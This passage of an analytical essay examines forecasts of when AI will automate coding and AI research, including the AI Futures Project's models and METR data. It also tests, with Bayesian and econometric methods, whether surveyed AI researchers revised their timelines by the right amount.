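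The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the AI Futures Project notes in a footnote that the first figure is a median among especially heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The differences in sample and calculation may explain some of the rise. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as METR found in an earlier study. Kokotajlo allows for some of these problems by using a doubling time of 5 months, although the raw figures imply about 2.

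He finds it striking that all three methods gave almost the same date, and it makes him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and, as they acknowledge, may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Kokotajlo also checks his forecast by estimating the pace of events relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, which takes 1.75 years to reach an automated coder. If progress since April 2025 has been 75% as fast as in the scenario, reaching that point would take 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. In April the project's estimate of this pace was about 65%. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, because the August comparison leaves out several older predictions.

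In the August update, the forecasters also specified that their dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowdown. They had previously been unclear about this, and some had assumed it even though their supporting documents implied the opposite. A small revision between April and August could therefore come from the change in this condition.

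The latest revision followed a METR report of 5 November 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's reaction that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In his model, this explosion, the period when AI improves itself with little human help, comes after an automated coder, so he must now expect the coder by 2027 at the latest.

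Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the project's new update. He thinks AI that can automate all of AI research is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. That is still a very early date, and it is for a harder milestone than an automated coder.

### Objections to extending the trend

The project's forecasters prefer to extend METR's trend with a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, rather than with a steady doubling time. They argue that AI will eventually do better than people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which cannot happen if the doubling time is steady.

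The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. In April 2025 the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 16 doublings short of Lifland's requirement of ten working years. Those doublings would take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each took 10% less time than the last. On the second curve, even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months, so raising the requirement from ten years to a thousand would add less than eight months, compared with two and a half years under steady doubling.

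In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing this one assumption in the December model could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had also tested steady doubling, which moved his date five years later, to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, his date was 2030.

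Kwa responded to the problem with a model that doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 inputs instead of 33 and estimates the share of AI research that machines can do. People do the rest, so research labour becomes twice as productive if machines can do half the work almost instantly, and 100 times as productive if they can do 99%. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Even with these cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation is 2032.

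This makes the general conclusion of rapid automation look less dependent on the growth curve, but it doesn't confirm the date for an automated coder. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. He also says the model probably can't be tested against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there is almost no history of the effect the model is meant to predict.

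Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, objects that METR's best-known figures require a model to succeed only half the time. This is a fair objection to treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days' work reliably. It applies less to this forecast, which uses 80% success. In the worked example, the stricter standard delays the date by about nine months at the faster doubling time. Requiring 99% would delay it further, but human engineers also fail at some tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic considered a standard above 90% for today's AIs because their abilities are so uneven, but settled on 80% because they expected later systems to be better at correcting their mistakes.

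A forecast that adds up gaps can leave some out. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply accepts the warning but says that earlier tests were more obviously far from what real automation needs. Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months for everything he hadn't thought of looks short, given how often people have discovered new gaps.

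The most important objection is that AI may speed up AI research much less than these models assume. Naam extends his criticism of METR's tidy tasks to these forecasts, citing internal data from Google and OpenAI. If AI can't finish real research tasks, it can't accelerate research by much, and the remaining doublings won't get quicker.

METR's November report supports the opposite view from Naam's but doesn't directly contradict it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, while Naam uses little or no data from the company. METR's estimate of a doubled pace relies on scores from well-specified tests, which Naam thinks exaggerate progress. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

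Even if the pace has doubled, we can't simply halve the 28 months in the worked example. The four-month doubling time comes from recent models, which AI was already helping to build, so halving the wait would count some of that help twice.

### How the models compare with surveys

The main advantage of a published model is that we can see why a forecast changed. When the date survey respondents gave for automating the job of AI researcher moved about twenty years earlier between 2022 and 2023, nobody could tell which beliefs had changed. By contrast, we can trace most of the project's five-year revision in 2025 to particular corrections and judge whether they were right.

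Forecasters can also state in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected progress on benchmarks to slow within a year or two, and that he would move his date earlier if it didn't. Progress stayed fast, and in April he moved his date earlier. Survey respondents leave no such record, so it is harder to tell whether they are responding to evidence or to the general mood.

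But the project's numbers come from very few people. Hundreds of researchers answered the survey question about AI researchers in 2023, while the August update gives the views of three colleagues. Those three probably also started out more convinced than most that full automation was near, since they spent years modelling it. Three FutureSearch forecasters who used the gaps method in 2025 had a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with Lifland's 2028. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that the FutureSearch forecasters then added about a year for government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that those companies would put other work first.

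Sharing a model doesn't produce agreement either. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were about two years apart in December 2025 and again in April 2026, although they had the same equations and data. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their dates for more general AI weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another researcher, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, first claimed to have a forecast between theirs, then looked more carefully and ended up close to Lifland's. The researcher made this revision without any new evidence, and a survey could not have distinguished it from any other revision.

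Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better recently. Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but predicting the next 18 months of progress is easier than predicting when AI could replace every programmer at a company.

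It may also be hard to tell when an automated coder has arrived. The definition depends on whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, and no company is likely to test both options. Uplift alone isn't enough to tell, because programmers who work 20 times as fast with AI may still be doing something that AI can't do without them. The people best able to judge will be inside the leading company, and they may have commercial reasons not to publish the answer.

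## Whether experts revise by the right amount

Forecasters can revise too much or too little, whether they explain their revisions or, like survey respondents, explain nothing. To judge the size of a revision, we need to know how much the evidence should have changed the forecast. The survey record fits the view that researchers were slow to respond to progress in machine programming, but it is too short to prove this, and at least part of the lag probably has other causes.

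### What a well-sized revision looks like

A revision is the right size if it matches the strength of the new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who thinks fast progress is 20% likely has odds of 1 to 4. After seeing evidence that is four times as likely with fast progress as without it, they should have even odds, or 50%.

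A forecaster who follows this rule can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average. If they expect next year's evidence to raise it from 50% to 60%, they should say 60% now. They can think a small rise is likely, but only if a less likely, larger fall balances it. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that each was too small.

This is true of probabilities, but not of median dates, which are what the surveys report. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving each year in a fast world and 3% in a slow one, and a forecaster thinks the two worlds are equally likely. The probability that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is:

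$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7)^t + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.97)^t$$

The probability that the milestone hasn't arrived falls to 50% after 5.3 years, which is the median. If a year passes without the milestone, the probability of the fast world drops from 50% to 42%, because such a year is more likely in the slow world (97%) than in the fast one (70%). The median moves to 8.1 years after the start, so the remaining wait grows from 5.3 years to 7.1 even though a year has passed.

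Suppose the same year also brought evidence of progress that is four times as likely in the fast world, such as a machine completing an easier version of the task. The probability of the fast world then rises to 74%, and the median moves to 3.9 years after the start. This is more than a year earlier than the original median, whereas a year of silence alone moved the median almost three years later.

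We have to include every outcome to check that the forecaster is coherent. We assume that if the milestone doesn't arrive, the evidence of progress appears with probability 80% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one.

| What happens in the first year | Chance | New median, in years from the start | New chance of arrival within 5.3 years of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives | 16.5% | Already reached | 100% |
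| No arrival, but evidence of progress | 37.7% | 3.9 | 62% |
| No arrival and no such evidence | 45.8% | 18.3 | 22% |

The probabilities in the last column average 50% when weighted by their chances, which is where the forecaster began. But the average is 40% among the cases in which the milestone didn't arrive. Anyone who studies milestones that machines still haven't reached should therefore expect a coherent forecaster's dates to drift later.

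If everyone knew that a milestone had a 10% chance of being reached each year, the median forecast would always be 6.6 years away, and the forecast date would slip by a year for every year the milestone wasn't reached. Alexander calls a similar pattern Platt's law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. He finds that the typical task's date slipped by three years between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, half the six years it would have slipped if forecasters had kept predicting the same wait. He thinks the date should ideally stay fixed unless there is new information, but six years without the milestone is itself new information, so some of the slippage was probably reasonable.

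His figures for the two oldest programming tasks put sorting long lists five years away in both 2016 and 2022. Writing simple Python code was ten years away in 2016 and three years away in 2022, so its date moved one year earlier, from 2026 to 2025. Researchers had apparently noticed some progress in writing code, but it is harder to say whether they should have moved the date further.

### Three tests of forecast revisions

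Economists have long tested forecasts for this kind of error. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, William Nordhaus (1987) studied forecasts that people revise several times before a single event, such as economic growth in a given year. If forecasters use everything they know, one revision shouldn't help to predict the next. Nordhaus found that revisions often followed others in the same direction, as if forecasters were responding to news gradually. His test can be run before the outcome is known, so it is useful for milestones that may be decades away.

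Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that remained after them:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}) + \text{noise}$$

If β is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, forecasts tend to move in the right direction but not far enough, and if it is negative, they tend to overshoot. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of US inflation. Under their model, the average forecast moved only about 45% as far as it should have.

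The average forecast can move too little even when each expert revises correctly. If each expert sees a different, imperfect part of the news, each is right to revise cautiously, but the group knows more than its average forecast reflects. This matters for surveys of AI researchers because many of them don't work on anything close to program synthesis.

We can check the size of the revision for one milestone from the surveys, beating the human benchmark across Atari games. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median forecast moved from late 2033 in the 2016 survey to 2024 in the 2019 survey, about ten years earlier. A machine met the milestone in March 2020, about four years before the revised date. The revision was therefore in the right direction and roughly 70% as large as it needed to be. But this is one milestone, and the 2019 survey also changed the standard for meeting it and the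 years listed in the question.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides the third test, which applies to changing probabilities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the probability *p* is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

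One example is a person waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should. Forecasts move too much if people keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and too little if people regularly become very confident with little movement.

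In an earlier draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, they moved their forecasts 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who moved their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others. We therefore can't assume from the start that forecasters under-react.

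### Why the survey rounds give these tests little power

AI Impacts has run four rounds, giving three revisions. The date for HLMI moved 1, 13 and then 5 years earlier. Nordhaus's test is meant to detect repeated moves in one direction like these, and silence can't explain them, because it moves dates later. But three revisions give only two pairs of successive revisions, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Full automation of labour also doesn't show the same pattern, since its date moved 26 years later, then 48 and 18 years earlier.

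We would need about 29 pairs of successive revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between them. With one survey round a year, that would take three decades. The 2019 survey adds a fifth round, but its new respondents received a different definition of human-level AI. Treating the 32 repeated tasks as separate histories doesn't solve the problem, because one event, such as the release of a strong language model, affects forecasts for many tasks at once.

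Comparing errors with revisions has a different weakness, which is that it requires an outcome and so can only include milestones that machines have already met. Those milestones disproportionately arrived early, and a sample of early arrivals will make almost any forecaster look too slow.

The movement test can't use median dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone reports only an expected value, no series of revisions can show that they are irrational, because the revisions may be small compared with the range of values the person thinks possible. A median date has much the same problem. A change from 2040 to 2030 and back is a bad sign if the forecaster claimed to know the date within two years, but unremarkable if they thought any year this century was plausible.

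We can instead follow the probability of a milestone by a fixed year. Rough straight-line estimates from the published dates put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at about 34% in 2016, 33% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 53% in 2024. The total movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.03. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, a hundred times as much. Each round also asks mostly new people, so random differences between samples would count as movement even if no individual had changed their mind.

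Under-reaction is especially hard to show from a single milestone, because a forecast can correctly rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly with each day that he doesn't make one, so an observer should revise the forecast only slightly each day.

### Were researchers slow to respond to program synthesis?

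Since the tests can't decide the matter, we have to compare explanations. The argument that researchers under-reacted has three premises:

1. By the summer of 2022, machines could write short programs from a description.
2. The evidence was public, and the respondents had seen it.
3. A well-sized revision would have put the Python milestone at the survey date or very close to it.

The first premise is sound because OpenAI had published Codex a year earlier. The third follows if respondents thought a language model could qualify for the milestone. Yet they typically predicted that the milestone was three or more years away.

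Respondents misjudged other tasks besides Python. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT met five milestones about three months after the survey closed. They had typically expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected machines to manage the tasks and the actual order. Other groups made similar errors. Metaculus users predicted that programs would be able to write programs five years later than they did, and expert panellists underestimated how well machines would do on hard contest problems.

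The second premise is the weak one, because a paper can be public for a year without a specialist in medical imaging reading it. Suppose 40% of respondents knew about Codex and thought the Python milestone was already feasible, while the other 60% still gave a median wait of ten years, with a constant chance each year. Averaging all their probabilities gives a combined median of 2.6 years, close to the three years in Alexander's table. Nobody in this example under-reacted, because the informed group revised fully and the others hadn't seen the news.

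The forecast was still too late, but how we should respond depends on why. If researchers saw the evidence and discounted it, we should probably move their other dates for coding milestones earlier. If they hadn't seen it, it would be better to show them what current systems can do and ask again. Both probably happened, and the survey has no question that distinguishes them.

### How much of the lag comes from the survey itself

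The lag could instead come mostly from the survey. A fitted median can't fall before the survey date, even if everyone thinks machines have already met the milestone. The fixed-years framing also produces later dates, and some respondents may have read "given only" as ruling out a model trained on public code. If these effects are large enough, they explain the whole lag without under-reaction.

The choice of framing alone could account for two of the five years, if the often-quoted 2027 is the combined Python date from the 2022 round and Alexander's 2025 comes only from the fixed-probabilities answers.

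A more radical view is that many respondents have no settled belief to revise. Alexander compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support "gays" serving in the military than "homosexuals". Adamczewski notes that answers depend so heavily on framing that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. If so, a revision would partly reflect whatever came to respondents' minds that year.

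But curve fitting can't explain much, since Adamczewski's alternatives hardly changed the combined forecasts. Averaging is also an unlikely explanation. For all six milestones where he compares the mean with the median, the mean gives a higher probability of arrival in the early years. His comparison doesn't include the Python milestone, where answers of zero years could be a bigger problem.

The wording of the Python question can't explain the errors on other tasks either. In 2019 a poker system called Pluribus beat leading professionals, and all three judges Alexander consulted agreed that this met the poker milestone. Respondents in 2022 still predicted that it would be met in 2027. A strict reader could object that Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker. But the form did let respondents mark a task as already done, and a few answered zero for such tasks. ChatGPT met five milestones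 after the survey, and the predicted dates for those were just as late.

An effect that stays the same in every round also can't explain a change between rounds. It could make the 2022 date too late, but it couldn't move the HLMI forecast 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The survey's design therefore explains a good part of the lag for Python, perhaps most of it for anyone who read the question strictly, but much less of the wider pattern.

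### Whether caution was justified

Respondents may have been right to be cautious if they were thinking about useful software rather than code. On this view, writing code is only one part of producing software, and machines have improved at that part much faster than at the rest. A forecaster who looks only at coding demonstrations would therefore expect finished products too soon.

There is now good evidence for the middle step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

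A simple calculation shows how this can happen without the code getting worse. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes 1.3 times as fast if:

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8} = 1.3$$

This gives an *s* of about 36%. If coding is around a third of the work, and design, review, testing and coordination are the rest, a gap of this size is what we should expect. Even infinitely fast coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent. (The 180% is the top of a range, and coding activity isn't the same as speed, so the 36% is only illustrative.)

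*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a less benign cause. It compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. Adoption brought a large but temporary increase in development speed, and lasting increases in code complexity and in the number of warnings from automatic code checkers. The paper estimates that these lasting increases were a major reason why development slowed down again, so some of the extra code created more work for the projects later.

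These studies support late dates for replacing a programmer or building a payment website that a shop would trust, but not for writing simple Python code, where there is nothing to release and a few tests are enough to check the result. The survey questions exclude adoption. Both studies measure people working with AI tools, whereas most of the newer milestones require a machine to work without further human input.

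The results of both studies also came out long after the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so they can show that cautious respondents were right but not that those respondents had good reasons. If respondents had been thinking about the gap between code and finished software, we would expect them to forecast a much later date for the payment website than for simple Python code, but in 2023 they gave each at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028.

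### Publicity after ChatGPT

Researchers changed their forecasts little before 2023, but that year they may have revised them too much, reacting to publicity rather than to what the systems could do. The 2022 round closed in August, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and AI was constantly in the news by the next round.

OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, before that year's survey began. For someone who followed the field closely, ChatGPT's release was modest evidence about capabilities, though GPT-4 was much stronger evidence the following March. Yet the HLMI forecast moved 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release, after moving only one year in the previous six, which included the releases of GPT-3 and Codex.

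Psychologists and economists have found biases that could produce this. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so their beliefs follow the most recent evidence. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 and sees evidence that should multiply those odds by four. The correct probability is then 50%, but if they give their earlier belief half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of the starting odds, they arrive at 67%. After a year with little progress, they would lower their forecast too much.

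Metaculus forecasts seem to have swung like this. Alexander reports that the forecast date for an easier version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, and that forecasters then added back about 15 years for no clear reason. The date dropped again around April 2022, when Google published the PaLM language model. It barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4. These forecasters appear to have overreacted to GPT-3 but not to ChatGPT, which was much more famous.

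Between 2022 and 2023, researchers mainly brought forward their forecasts for language tasks, which doesn't look like general excitement. Among the repeated tasks in the results of Grace and colleagues, the average wait shortened by about 2.6 years for 12 tasks involving language or speech, 1.3 years for three physical tasks and 0.8 years for seven games. After subtracting the year that had passed, the forecast dates moved about 1.6 years earlier for language tasks and hardly moved for the others. The grouping is a judgement, and ChatGPT's publicity was also about language, so it may have contributed to the shift.

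Most respondents in 2023 also thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so these judgments draw on first-hand experience, although recent progress is easier to remember.

Publicity can also lead experts to revise by the right amount. Alexander quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines" and discuss them more. Someone who had ignored Codex might finally think about it because of ChatGPT, and their revision would then be a late response to old evidence.

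Under-reaction and over-reaction may be parts of the same habit. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A researcher could revise a forecast too much when a chatbot becomes popular and too little when a system solves unfamiliar programming problems.

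If experts overreacted, their next revision should partly reverse the last one, whereas if they responded late, it should continue in the same direction. In the 2024 round, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier. This favours the delayed response only slightly, because AI also improved during 2024 and the publicity continued.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

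More rounds of the same survey would help, but small experiments within one round could help much sooner because AI Impacts already assigns questions at random.

To separate ignorance from under-reaction, the organisers could show half of the respondents a short, dated description of what coding systems have already done, then ask everyone for a forecast. If the half who read it give much earlier dates than the rest, the rest hadn't known about those results. If the dates hardly differ, either respondents already knew about the results or they discounted what they read. The survey should therefore also ask everyone which results they had already heard of.

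Surveys should include a version of the Python question in which the system may have trained on public code, and should first ask whether this is already feasible. If most people say yes, wording and curve fitting explain most of that milestone's lag. Also asking the same people when they expect code that passes a set of tests, and when they expect a product with paying users, would show whether they have in mind a gap between the two that would justify their caution.

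The effect of publicity is harder to test because nobody can schedule publicity. If a standing panel gave forecasts every month, researchers could compare its response to a famous product that adds little with its response to an obscure paper that adds a lot. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related test of whether large changes in forecasts come before major advances. Forecasts that change only after the headlines are of little use as a warning.

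Checking whether experts revise by the right amount works better with people who answer more than once. According to Alexander, about 45 of the respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, almost as many as in the matched panel from 2019. But each person sees only four of the 32 tasks. If the organisers randomly assigned the tasks again in 2022, the expected number of people who answered the Python question in both rounds is less than one.
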